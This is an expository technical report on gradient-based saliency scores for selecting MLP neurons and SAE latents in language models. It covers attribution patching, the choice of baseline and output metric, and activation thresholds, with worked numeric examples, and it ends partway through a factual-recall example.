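# Gradient-based saliency for selecting neurons in interpretability research

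## What a neuron score is meant to estimate

Gradient-based saliency methods rank the internal units of a neural network by how strongly a chosen output responds to a small change in each one. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these methods on language models to narrow hundreds of thousands of neurons down to a number they can study individually. They may then describe those neurons in words, switch them off, or raise and lower their activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. The scores are a shortcut for a measurement that researchers could make directly on the model with enough computing time, and they are good to the extent that they predict it.

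### Neurons and other units

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer adds to this vector through attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The neurons discussed in this report are inside the MLP.

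In the simplest design, the MLP multiplies the residual vector x by a weight matrix, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix, the down-projection, to get back to the size of the residual stream. Llama-type models use a gated design with an extra matrix on the input side. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing such neurons, write the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream as

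Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

The three w's are the neuron's weight vectors, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Everything in front of w_out is a single number, the neuron's activation h. Since the direction w_out is fixed after training, only the size and sign of the neuron's contribution to the residual stream along that direction vary from token to token.

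A neuron here is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons instead scored the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about a hundred times fewer units to account for the model's behaviour when they used the hidden coordinates. They hypothesise that each hidden coordinate is a natural unit because the nonlinearity acts on it separately, whereas the down-projection mixes the coordinates.

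Gating allows large negative activations, which matters for any ranking. Swish never falls below about −0.28, but w_in · x has no such floor, so a positive gate and a very negative second factor give a large negative activation. Gerstner and Schütze ran the open model OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens and examined a last-layer neuron whose output direction nearly matches the token "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the other factor negative, so the neuron mostly suppressed "again". Its behaviour was easiest to interpret in the 17% of cases where both factors were negative and their product positive. The strongest of these activations occurred where "again" was the correct, or at least a plausible, next token. A plain list of the neuron's largest activations would have left these cases out.

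Some of the evidence in later sections concerns a different unit, the latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Many researchers doubt that single neurons are the right thing to look at, since one neuron may take part in several unrelated concepts and one concept may be spread over many neurons. An SAE is a separate small network whose developers train it to rebuild a model's activation vector from a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In the usual form, the latents are

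f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is a nonlinearity, W_enc a weight matrix and the b's are offsets. Each latent also has a decoder direction, and the sum of the decoder directions, each times its latent's value, approximates the original x. For scoring purposes a latent behaves like a neuron: it has one activation per token, and the output has a gradient with respect to it. The differences are that the rebuilt vector is never exact, which leaves an error that no latent accounts for, and that somebody has to train the SAE first. Arora and colleagues give both as reasons to go back to plain neurons.

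### The output metric

Researchers judge a neuron's importance by its effect on an output metric, m, the single number whose change they want to explain. The metric can be the log-probability of one token or the loss on a whole completion. A very common choice is the difference between two logits. For instance, Arora and colleagues feed the model "The parents" and take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

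The choice of metric determines which neurons score highest. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct continuation is "Mary", and measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A neuron that makes names in general more likely raises both logits, so its effect cancels in the difference, as does the effect of the part of the model that recognises the sentence pattern. Such neurons would have counted if he had used the log-probability of "Mary" alone. On a single prompt, the difference still includes any fixed bias towards one name. Nanda notes that GPT-2 Small has a bias of about 1 in favour of "John", against a total difference of about 3, and that this bias cancels only when one averages over the prompt and a copy with the names swapped.

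### Ablation and activation patching

The direct way to learn what a neuron does to m is to change its activation by hand, let the rest of the network run on from there, and compare:

effect = m(with the actual h) − m(with h replaced by a baseline value b)

Zero ablation sets b to 0, while mean ablation sets b to the neuron's average over a large body of text. Mean ablation takes more work but is often more sensible, because zero is an unusual value for a neuron that is normally close to some non-zero value, and the network's response to it may have little to do with the behaviour under study.

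In activation patching, b is the neuron's value on another input. Nanda's second prompt is the same sentence with Mary handing over the bag, which changes the right answer to "John". Because the prompts differ only in who gave the bag, patching an activation from one run into the other tests for that difference. It does not detect processing that the two prompts share, and Nanda says explicitly that his comparison does not show how the model recognises the task. Ablation does not exclude this shared processing, so it will also flag neurons that keep the sentence grammatical.

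Patching can run in either direction. Nanda copies activations from the prompt with the desired answer into the run on the other prompt and looks for those that are enough to restore that answer. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) does the reverse, overwriting activations on the desired prompt and measuring how much this weakens the answer. Nanda considers restoration much stronger evidence, but thinks both are worth having.

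A gradient score approximates the effect of ablating or patching a neuron, with less compute than measuring it directly. In later sections, whether a score is accurate or misleading depends on how well it matches the measured effect.

### Why researchers do not measure every neuron

Each intervention needs its own forward pass, which is one complete run of the network on the prompt. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden MLP units each, or 458,752 neurons in total. The same calculation gives about 2.3 million neurons for the 70B model and about 6.7 million for the 405B model.

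At ten forward passes of the 8B model per second, ablating each neuron in turn across a whole prompt would take close to 13 hours. Testing each neuron separately at each token would take a year and a half, since a prompt of 1,024 tokens has about 470 million neuron-position pairs. Kramár and colleagues give 2.7 billion such pairs for Chinchilla, a 70B model, at the same prompt length. One prompt is also rarely enough. The subject-verb benchmark that Arora and colleagues use has 300 training pairs per task, so even whole-prompt ablation would need some 138 million runs. Batching and faster hardware reduce the time needed, but not enough to make this routine. Using SAE latents instead of neurons does not avoid the problem. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) work at OpenAI with an SAE of 2 million latents and rule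 out one forward pass per latent for the same reason.

### The gradient as a substitute

The gradient of m with respect to a neuron's activation h, written ∂m/∂h, is the rate at which m changes as h moves slightly from its current value while the weights and input stay fixed. If the gradient is 0.5, raising h by 0.01 raises m by about 0.005. Backpropagation computes this gradient, using the same procedure that computes derivatives with respect to the weights during training. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron at every position.

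Estimating the effects of all possible patches between two prompts with gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than separately patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt. The same arithmetic gives a speed-up of more than seven million times for the model's 307,200 neurons.

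The gradient score only estimates the effect of ablating or patching a neuron, because the derivative describes small changes around the current activation, while ablation and patching may move the activation far from it. Both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimate as a filter. They rank neurons by its absolute size, then patch the top ones. With this procedure, scoring a neuron far too low is a more serious error than scoring it too high. Patching reveals a score that was too high and wastes only one run, but a neuron that scored far too low is never patched, so the error goes undetected.

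The word "saliency" comes from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to each pixel of an image. They plotted the magnitudes as an "image-specific class saliency map", which shows where small changes to the image would affect the score most. Researchers who score neurons also use derivatives, but take them with respect to values inside the network instead of its input.

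Neuron scores can be combined across prompts because a neuron is the same neuron on every prompt, whereas a pixel's position has no consistent meaning from one picture to the next. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make this point about SAE latents, which are shared across tokens and prompts. Averaging the scores over many tokens and prompts reduces the noise that comes from any particular wording. Subtracting the scores for two completions of the same prompt removes much of what the completions have in common. A later section discusses whether the well-known objections to saliency maps also apply to neurons.

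### Three questions a selection can serve

People select neurons for different purposes, and a good list for one purpose can be a poor list for another. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Which neurons respond to this input?
- Which neurons does this output depend on?
- Which neurons could one use to change the output?

Suppose three neurons each have a baseline value of zero on the same prompt. Neuron A has a high activation, but m has almost no gradient with respect to it, so A responds to the input but removing it would probably leave m unchanged. Neuron B has a moderate activation and a moderate gradient, and the output depends on it. Neuron C has an activation of zero and a very large gradient. It contributed nothing because it is already at its baseline, but a researcher who wants to raise m should try C first.

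Activation-only scores select both neurons like A and neurons like B, without distinguishing between them. Most work on describing neurons relies on activations alone. For example, *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, a dataset posted on the forum LessWrong, lists 32 text snippets that strongly activate each of the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B. It shows when a neuron fires but not what effect that has. Some gradient-free scores also take output weights into account. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) ranks neurons by the absolute activation times the length of the neuron's output vector, which is exactly the size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. This corrects for neurons with large activations but tiny output weights. It still doesn't account for the output metric m, and a neuron can add a long vector in a direction that has no effect on m.

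Gradient-based scores are used for the other two questions, and which one depends on whether the score includes the activation. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, the gradient alone favours latents that "could maximally cause" a completion, whether or not they are active, so it suits a search for something to steer with. Attribution, which combines the gradient with the activation (the next section gives the formula), favours latents that "did maximally cause" the completion. They add that attribution makes most sense on completions that the model itself produced. It is slightly odd to ask what caused a text that somebody else wrote.

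Some experimental evidence supports keeping detection and control apart. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared several ways of building a direction inside a model for a given concept. They used ten language models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters and 15 tasks, such as the gender of a pronoun or the language of a text. The methods include averaging the differences in activations between contrasting examples, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence, and averaging the differences in gradients with respect to those activations. They tested how well each direction detects the concept, and how far adding it to the model's activations shifts the probability of the target token without noticeably harming the model's general language ability. The activation directions were better at detecting the concept, but the gradient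 directions were about twice as effective at shifting the output.

These are directions in the residual stream, not single neurons, so the result applies to neurons only by analogy. The advantage of activation gradients also largely vanished when Drechsel and Herbold used all layers jointly instead of picking the best one. The activation method is at a disadvantage too, because activations for "he" and "she" differ only once the word is in the text, whereas an intervention has to act before the model produces it. To test this, they selected SAE latents from the earlier position, and the average shift in probability rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below what the gradient methods reached. The disadvantage may well explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Neither of their tests measures dependence, that is, which parts of the model produced an answer when nobody intervened.

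## Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient

Researchers estimate how much an output depends on a neuron by multiplying the neuron's gradient by the difference between its activation and a baseline value.

### The Taylor expansion behind the score

Take a single neuron at a single token position, and keep the weights, the input and the other neurons in its layer as they are. The metric m is then a function of one number, the activation h. Later layers still react to h, and the function includes their reaction. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces this function with its tangent line at the actual activation. At the baseline value b, the tangent line gives

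m(b) ≈ m(h) + (b − h) × ∂m/∂h

which is the same as

m(h) − m(b) ≈ (h − b) × ∂m/∂h

The left-hand side is the effect that an ablation or patching run would measure. Every term on the right-hand side comes from runs of the unaltered model. If b is zero, the right-hand side is h × ∂m/∂h, the gradient-times-activation score.

The tangent line leaves out curvature in m. For a zero baseline, the neglected term is h²/2 times the second derivative of m at some point between 0 and h, so the error can grow quickly with the size of the activation. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) dropped this term mainly because it takes a lot of computation. They also expected it to be small in networks that use ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This second reason applies less well to Llama-type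 models, which use the smoother Swish. A later section covers the cases in which the error is serious.

A positive score means the neuron raised m compared with the baseline, and a negative score means it lowered m. The product also handles negative activations correctly, which are common in gated MLPs. A neuron with an activation of −3 and a gradient of −0.2 scores +0.6, whereas a list of the largest activations would put it at the bottom. If m is a loss, a positive score means the neuron made the model do worse, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing put a minus sign in front of the product.

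The score comes from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network to make it faster. In 1990, LeCun and colleagues used a Taylor expansion for this in their Optimal Brain Damage method, but they kept only the second-order term. Molchanov and colleagues later kept the first-order term instead, and Figurnov and colleagues independently developed a similar measure in the same year. Pruning removes the units with the smallest scores, while interpretability researchers look for those with the largest. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the score to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. For language models, Nanda developed attribution patching, which replaces the zero baseline with the neuron's value on a second prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, then scored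 the connections between components in the same way.

### Activation, gradient and product compared

Suppose the metric is m = 0.1A + 2B + 3C, where A, B and C are the activations of three neurons, and their values on some prompt are 8, 1.5 and 0.02. The gradients are the coefficients.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 |

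Ranking by activation gives A, B, C, and ranking by gradient gives C, B, A. Ranking by the product gives B, A, C. Setting B to zero would lower m from 3.86 to 0.86, a drop of 3.0, which is B's score. The scores are exact here because m is linear and so matches its tangent line, but in a real network they are estimates.

Ranking by gradient alone puts C first, although C contributed only 0.06 on this prompt. In the terms Dupre la Tour and Mossing use, C could raise m the most, but B actually raised it the most.

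Even for steering the model, a large gradient is only a starting point. If neuron C never exceeds 0.05 on ordinary text, adding a whole unit to its activation would take it to about twenty times its usual maximum, and the gradient at 0.02 is weak evidence about what the network would do at that level. It makes more sense to compare neurons by gradient times the distance each activation can plausibly move.

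Another advantage of the product is that it does not depend on a neuron's scale. In a gated MLP, one could double a neuron's input vector w_in and halve its output vector w_out without changing the model's output on any text. The activation would double and the gradient would halve, so the neuron would rise in a ranking by activation and fall in a ranking by gradient, but the product of the two would stay the same.

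### Choosing the baseline

Depending on the baseline, the same formula estimates the effect of zero ablation, mean ablation or activation patching. To see how much the baseline matters, suppose that A, B and C have average activations of 7.9, 0.5 and 0 over a large body of text, and activations of 3, 1.5 and 0 on a contrasting prompt.

| Neuron | Score against zero | Score against the average | Score against the other prompt |
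|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All of these numbers are correct, but each column ranks the neurons differently. With zero as the baseline, A's score includes a contribution that it makes on almost any text. Using the average as the baseline removes that contribution, and A drops to last place. With the other prompt as the baseline, A ranks first, and B scores zero because it is equally active on both prompts and so cannot explain why the model answers them differently.

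A contrasting prompt gives the most specific result but takes the most work. The two prompts should differ in one detail and line up token by token, and Nanda calls constructing them laborious. At every position before the prompts diverge, the activations are identical, so the scores are zero. The gradient has to come from the run in which the researcher would intervene. Nanda uses the prompt with the other answer for this run, while Kramár and colleagues use the prompt with the desired answer.

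With a zero baseline, one prompt is enough. Nanda tried this on attention weights, which determine how much information an attention head moves from one position to another. He found the method crude but useful, since it works on any text in which a head does something interesting. Without a second prompt to control for shared processing, it also picked up what seemed to be connections that help the model work out that a name should come next. A zero baseline also allows scoring on more prompts than anyone could write matching counterparts for. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used one to score the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

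Using a neuron's average activation as the baseline requires no second prompt, and it discounts activity that the neuron shows on all prompts. The average is also usually closer to the actual activation than zero is, so the gradient is likely to change less between them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use this baseline for SAE latents, averaging over a large set of prompts.

The baseline in the score can differ from the intervention in the later test. Arora and colleagues scored neurons against the contrasting sentence where they had one and against zero otherwise, and in both cases tested the selected neurons with mean ablation. With the zero baseline, the score estimates the effect of setting a neuron's activation to zero, while the test measures the effect of setting it to its mean. A neuron like A would get a score of 0.8 but show almost no effect in the test.

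### Computing the scores

The procedure for one prompt is short:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the activation h of every neuron at every position.
2. Compute m from the logits.
3. Run one backward pass from m and collect ∂m/∂h for each stored activation. One has to ask the software for the activations' gradients explicitly.
4. Subtract the baseline value from each activation and multiply the result by the gradient. This gives one score per neuron and position.
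5. Combine the scores over positions, repeat for the other prompts, combine again, and sort the neurons.

The gradient estimate depends on whether h is read before or after the MLP's nonlinearity, even though overwriting a neuron before the nonlinearity has the same effect as overwriting it afterwards with the corresponding value. Kramár and colleagues prefer the value after the nonlinearity, because m is then closer to a linear function of h.

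A zero or average baseline needs no contrasting prompt, so each prompt takes one forward pass instead of two, plus the backward pass. Computing the averages requires running the model over a large body of text, but only once.

The memory requirement is moderate. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Llama 3 8B has about 470 million neuron activations, which take up 0.94 gigabytes at two bytes each. The gradients need another 0.94 gigabytes, as do the activations from a contrasting prompt. The model's weights need about 16 gigabytes at the same precision. The backward pass also requires storing other intermediate results, as in training. More prompts take more time but not more memory, because each prompt's scores can be added to a running total.

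Shilov and colleagues reduced this further by scoring neurons only at the last position of each prompt, where the model predicts the next token. That leaves one score per neuron on each prompt, or less than a megabyte. However, the method misses neurons that are only involved earlier in the text. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that in "2+5=", for example, it would miss any neurons that may process the 2 and the 5 at the positions of those tokens.

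SAE latents need one more step. Dupre la Tour and Mossing run the backward pass to the layer's activation vector a, which gives a gradient vector g. By the chain rule, the gradient for latent i is the dot product of g with the latent's decoder direction d_i. One backward pass is therefore enough for all the latents, with a few dot products for each. For simplicity, they also replace the latent's activation with the dot product of a and d_i, ignoring the SAE's encoder and nonlinearity. As a result, a latent can get a non-zero score even where the SAE would set it to zero.

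Because the estimate is linear, adding up a neuron's scores over all positions gives the estimated effect of ablating it throughout the prompt. Scores can also be added across neurons in the same layer, but Nanda warns that this does not hold across layers. An early neuron's gradient already includes its effects through later neurons, so a sum over layers counts some effects more than once.

### How the output metric changes the ranking

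A neuron's score is always a score for a particular m, and the common choices of m are related in ways that one can work out. Write z_k for the logit of token k, p_k for its probability, and y for the token of interest. Then

∂log p_y/∂h = ∂z_y/∂h − Σ_k p_k × ∂z_k/∂h

The log-probability score thus equals the logit score minus a weighted average of the logit scores over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount gets a high score if m is the logit of y, and a score of zero if m is its log-probability. Zero is the better score, since such a shift leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A drawback of the log-probability score is that all scores on a prompt become small when the model is almost certain of y, because the two terms nearly cancel.

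For the plain probability, ∂p_y/∂h = p_y × ∂log p_y/∂h, so probability and log-probability rank neurons identically on a single prompt. The two metrics differ when one averages over prompts, because the probability metric gives little weight to prompts on which the model gives y a low probability. They also differ when one checks the scores by patching. Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 0.01% on one prompt and 90% on the other. A patch that closes half of the gap in log-probability raises the probability only to about 1%, which looks like a failure on a plot of probabilities. Nanda advises against using probability as the metric for this reason, and suspects that it is why an influential earlier study of factual recall had to patch windows of ten layers at a time to see an effect.

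He advises using the logit difference when there are two competing answers, and otherwise the logit or log-probability of the correct one. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference may suit a gradient estimate because it is linear in the final logits, but they chose the negative log-probability for their experiments. The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer one subtracts, and that choice may be arbitrary if several continuations are plausible.

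Subtracting the logit of a wrong answer can also mislead because the metric rises whether the right answer gains support or the wrong one loses it. In Nanda's example, one prompt asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower and another for the city of the Colosseum, and the metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". When he patches activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, two token positions matter: "Tower", which lines up with "um", and "el", which lines up with "se". He guesses that the model recognises the two buildings at different points in their names. A patch at one position would then add information about the Eiffel Tower, while a patch at the other would destroy information about the Colosseum. Neurons that do either could likewise score highly. Comparing "Paris" with several European capitals would reduce the problem.

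Many prompts have no natural wrong answer. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues used the sum of the model's five highest logits. This metric selects neurons that support any of the five candidates and, by the argument above, neurons that raise all logits together. Shilov and colleagues used the log-probability of the token the model ranked highest, which requires no labels. They also tried the token that actually came next in the text and the margin between the top two predictions. These choices made far less difference than leaving out the gradient.

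No metric has become standard. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on methods even for activation patching, which many of these scores are meant to approximate. Two lists of top neurons are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same metric, or if someone has checked that the choice of metric makes no difference.

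### Signed and absolute scores

To combine a neuron's scores over many prompts, researchers can average either the signed scores or their absolute values. Suppose neuron D scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, while neuron E scores +0.5 on all of them. E ranks higher by signed average (0.5 versus 0), but D ranks higher by absolute average (2 versus 0.5).

The signed average is close to useless when m is the training loss and the prompts are ordinary training text. Increasing a neuron's activation by 1% everywhere has the same effect as making its output vector w_out 1% longer. The average of h × ∂m/∂h is therefore the slope of the average loss with respect to the length of w_out, and training adjusts the weights until such slopes are close to zero. As a result, even a very important neuron in a well-trained model has a signed average near zero.

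This is essentially why Optimal Brain Damage discarded the first-order term. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the individual scores still vary around zero, and that the size of this variation is informative. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. To compare signed and absolute values using measured effects instead of estimates, they also removed each of a bird classifier's 4,224 feature maps (the counterparts of neurons in an image network) in turn and recorded the change in loss. Deleting the maps with the smallest absolute change first preserved accuracy better than starting with those whose removal lowered the loss most. Removing one map may reduce the loss when the rest of the network is intact, but many large changes together make the network unstable.

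The argument about training does not apply to a narrow set of prompts that share a behaviour, or to a metric such as a logit difference. Signed averages can work well in these cases, provided that a higher m means better performance on every prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones, and m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", with a gradient of 0.5. The neuron scores +1 on plural prompts and −1 on singular prompts, so its average can be zero even though it helps the model on both. If m is instead the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, as in Arora and colleagues' experiments, the gradient changes sign on singular prompts and the neuron scores +1 on every prompt.

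Kramár and colleagues define a neuron's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but they estimate it by averaging absolute scores. They accept the mismatch because it makes them less likely to overlook a neuron. However, noise does not cancel in an average of absolute scores. A neuron whose scores vary randomly around zero keeps an average absolute score of about 0.8 standard deviations regardless of the number of prompts, and it may outrank a neuron with a small but reliable effect. Keeping both averages takes almost no extra computation, and a large gap between them shows which neurons have effects that depend on the prompt.

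Within a single prompt, one must also choose whether to take absolute values before or after averaging over positions. Molchanov and colleagues average the signed scores over all positions in an image, take the absolute value, and then average over images. For text, this method estimates how much m would change, in either direction, if one ablated the neuron throughout each prompt. Taking the absolute value at each position before averaging doesn't correspond to any single intervention.

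Selecting only the highest positive scores leaves out neurons that suppress the output. Shilov and colleagues, who use absolute scores, found two neurons in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B that suppress the word "fraction". After "we could conceivably give", the model's top prediction is "fractions", with a probability of 21%. Setting the two neurons to zero raises that probability to 74%. If m is the log-probability of the top prediction, their signed scores should be negative, so a list of the most positive neurons would omit them.

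## Activation thresholds and other cut-offs

To select neurons, researchers must decide how to use each neuron's activation and where to cut off the final ranking. The activation can be a condition the neuron must meet before researchers consider its gradient, a value multiplied by the gradient, or a difference between two prompts. Published methods combine these choices in different ways, so the same model and prompt can yield quite different lists of neurons.

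### A minimum activation, then the gradient

The simplest rule discards every neuron whose activation is below some threshold and ranks the rest by gradient. In the example from the last section, neurons A, B and C had activations of 8, 1.5 and 0.02 and gradients of 0.1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 1 removes C, and the gradient then ranks B above A, as does the product of activation and gradient. A threshold of 2 also removes B and leaves only A, even though m depends far more on B than on A (3.0 versus 0.8). You can't tell from the activations alone that a threshold of 1 is safe and a threshold of 2 is not.

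Above the threshold, the size of the activation does not affect a neuron's rank. A neuron with an activation of 1.1 and a gradient of 2.1 ranks ahead of one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 2, although activation times gradient is about 2.3 for the first and 20 for the second. A neuron with an activation of 0.99 is excluded, whatever its gradient.

An activation threshold is more useful for describing neurons in words than for finding the neurons that an output depends on. Descriptions are usually based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, so they probably don't apply to a prompt on which the neuron is at 2% of its maximum. A minimum activation excludes such neurons. It adds little when the aim is to explain an output, because multiplying gradient by activation, with a zero baseline, already gives nearly inactive neurons a low score unless their gradient is very large.

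### Fixed, quantile and z-score thresholds

A fixed threshold is the same number for every neuron. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses a threshold of 0 in one of its baselines, which ranks neurons by how often their activation is above 0. Zero is a natural boundary in a ReLU network, where a neuron is either off or on. Whether a neuron exceeds any other fixed threshold depends on its scale, so rescaling its weights could lift it over the threshold without changing the model's behaviour.

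A quantile threshold compares a neuron's activation with the values that neuron takes over a large body of text, requiring it to exceed, for example, 99.9% of them. This makes the neuron's scale irrelevant. The quantile also determines how many neurons pass on average, which at 99.9% is about 459 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3 8B per token. However, extreme quantiles need a lot of text, since getting 100 examples above the 99.999th percentile takes 10 million tokens. Gerstner and Schütze needed about five days on a single A100 graphics processor to record activation statistics for OLMo-7B over their 20 million tokens, although they think faster code is possible and each model needs only one such run. Another difficulty is that in ReLU networks, a neuron that fires on fewer than 0.1% of tokens has a 99.9% quantile of zero, so even its faintest activation passes.

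A z-score measures how far an activation lies from the neuron's average, in standard deviations:

z = (h − mean) / standard deviation

This is easier to compute, since it needs only a running mean and variance for each neuron. But the same z-score is equally rare for two neurons only if their activations have similarly shaped distributions. For a normal distribution, about 0.6% of values lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so about 2,800 neurons of Llama 3 8B would pass that cut-off per token. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 16% of values lie that far from the mean in either direction.

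Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that activations in GPT-2 were close to normally distributed on five text classification datasets. The average skewness was within 0.01 of zero, and the average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was between 3.0 and 3.9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. But they measured coordinates of the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, not MLP neurons. A normal distribution probably fits MLP neurons less well, because their activations are the output of a nonlinearity that squeezes many values towards zero.

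The same experiments suggest that a range of activations may work better than a minimum. Haider and colleagues computed each unit's mean and standard deviation on examples of one concept, and treated activations within 2.5 standard deviations of that mean as belonging to the concept. They then took a GPT-2 model trained to sort articles into 14 classes and selected the half of the units in its penultimate layer with the highest activations for a target class. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target class and by 15 points on the other classes. When they set the units to zero only while their activations were inside the range, accuracy fell by 78 and 1.5 points. A unit can apparently take part in different concepts at different levels of activation, which a single minimum cannot separate. The result was less clear on a set of news stories, where using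 the range protected accuracy on the other topics but lowered the model's probability for those topics by more than zeroing the units entirely did (22 points versus 16).

Shilov and colleagues tried multiplying the gradient by the absolute z-score instead of the absolute activation, but using the absolute activation worked better in their comparison.

### Silent and negative neurons

Neuron C has looked negligible until now because its average activation was 0. Suppose instead that its average over ordinary text is 2. Its score against this average is (0.02 − 2) × 3 = −5.94, so m is 5.94 lower on this prompt than it would be with C at its usual level. This is by far the largest effect of the three, compared with 2.0 for B and 0.01 for A against their own averages. C matters because it is nearly inactive on this prompt, so any minimum activation would remove it, whether the minimum is a fixed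 value, a high quantile or a high z-score.

Looking for unusual activations in both directions avoids this. If the standard deviations of A, B and C are 1, 0.4 and 0.5, their z-scores are 0.1, 2.5 and about −4. Requiring an absolute z-score of at least 2 keeps B and C and removes A, which is at its usual level. The rules discussed so far thus give these selections:

| Rule | Selected neurons, in order |
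|---|---|
| Activation of at least 1, then gradient | B, A |
| Activation of at least 2, then gradient | A |
| Absolute z-score of at least 2, then gradient | C, B |
| Product against zero | B, A, C |
| Absolute product against the average | C, B, A |

Silent neurons are another reason to read activations after the nonlinearity. In a ReLU network, a silent neuron has a negative input to the ReLU, where the slope is zero. The gradient with respect to that input is therefore zero, and so is the score, whatever the baseline. The gradient with respect to the ReLU's output can still be nonzero.

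In gated MLPs, any positive activation threshold also excludes neurons that raise m through a large negative activation. Applying the threshold to the absolute activation keeps them, but it treats positive and negative activations alike.

Even a threshold on absolute activation can remove the cases that are easiest to interpret. For the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that activations reach 3.48 when both of the neuron's factors are positive and −5.12 when only the gate is positive. They could best interpret the cases where both factors are negative, but the activation there never exceeds 1.58, so an absolute threshold of 2 would remove all of them. These activations are small because Swish cannot fall below about −0.28, so even when w_in · x is −5, the activation is at most 1.4.

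Some researchers apply the threshold to the gate alone. Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, counts a neuron as active on a token if Swish(w_gate · x) is above 0. Le uses these counts to choose training examples, not neurons. As a rule for selecting neurons, this threshold would work badly for the "again" neuron, because it would count the neuron as active where it suppresses "again" and as inactive where both factors are negative and it supports the word.

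A better rule would set a separate threshold for each combination of signs. Gerstner and Schütze already collect some of the data this requires, namely the average activation and the 16 most strongly activating texts for each of the four combinations. The product needs no such adjustment, because the neuron can still score high at an activation of 1.5 if the gradient is large enough.

### The product and the activation difference as filters

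Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient filters neurons gradually. A neuron with half the activation of another needs twice the gradient to get the same score, but it isn't excluded for falling just below an arbitrary activation threshold.

Multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts also filters out neurons that are equally active on both. How much this changes the selection depends on the task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares the zero-baseline score with the activation-difference score on a training set of 400 examples, using a modified backward pass that a later section explains. The top 50 neurons were identical and in the same order, and 944 of the top 1,024 appeared on both lists. We would expect this agreement if the important neurons are close to zero on the contrasting sentence, or if their activations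 change sign between the two sentences, because the difference is then twice the activation. For tasks like this one, writing contrasting sentences may not be worth the effort, at least for choosing candidates.

There is some evidence from factual recall that both factors are needed. In an exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, which has 239,616 MLP neurons, one researcher used the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with San Francisco in place of Dallas. On the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 33.5% and "Sacramento" 0.07%. The metric was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". The researcher multiplied the metric's gradient on the Dallas prompt by the difference in each neuron's activation between the two prompts, then patched the top neurons.

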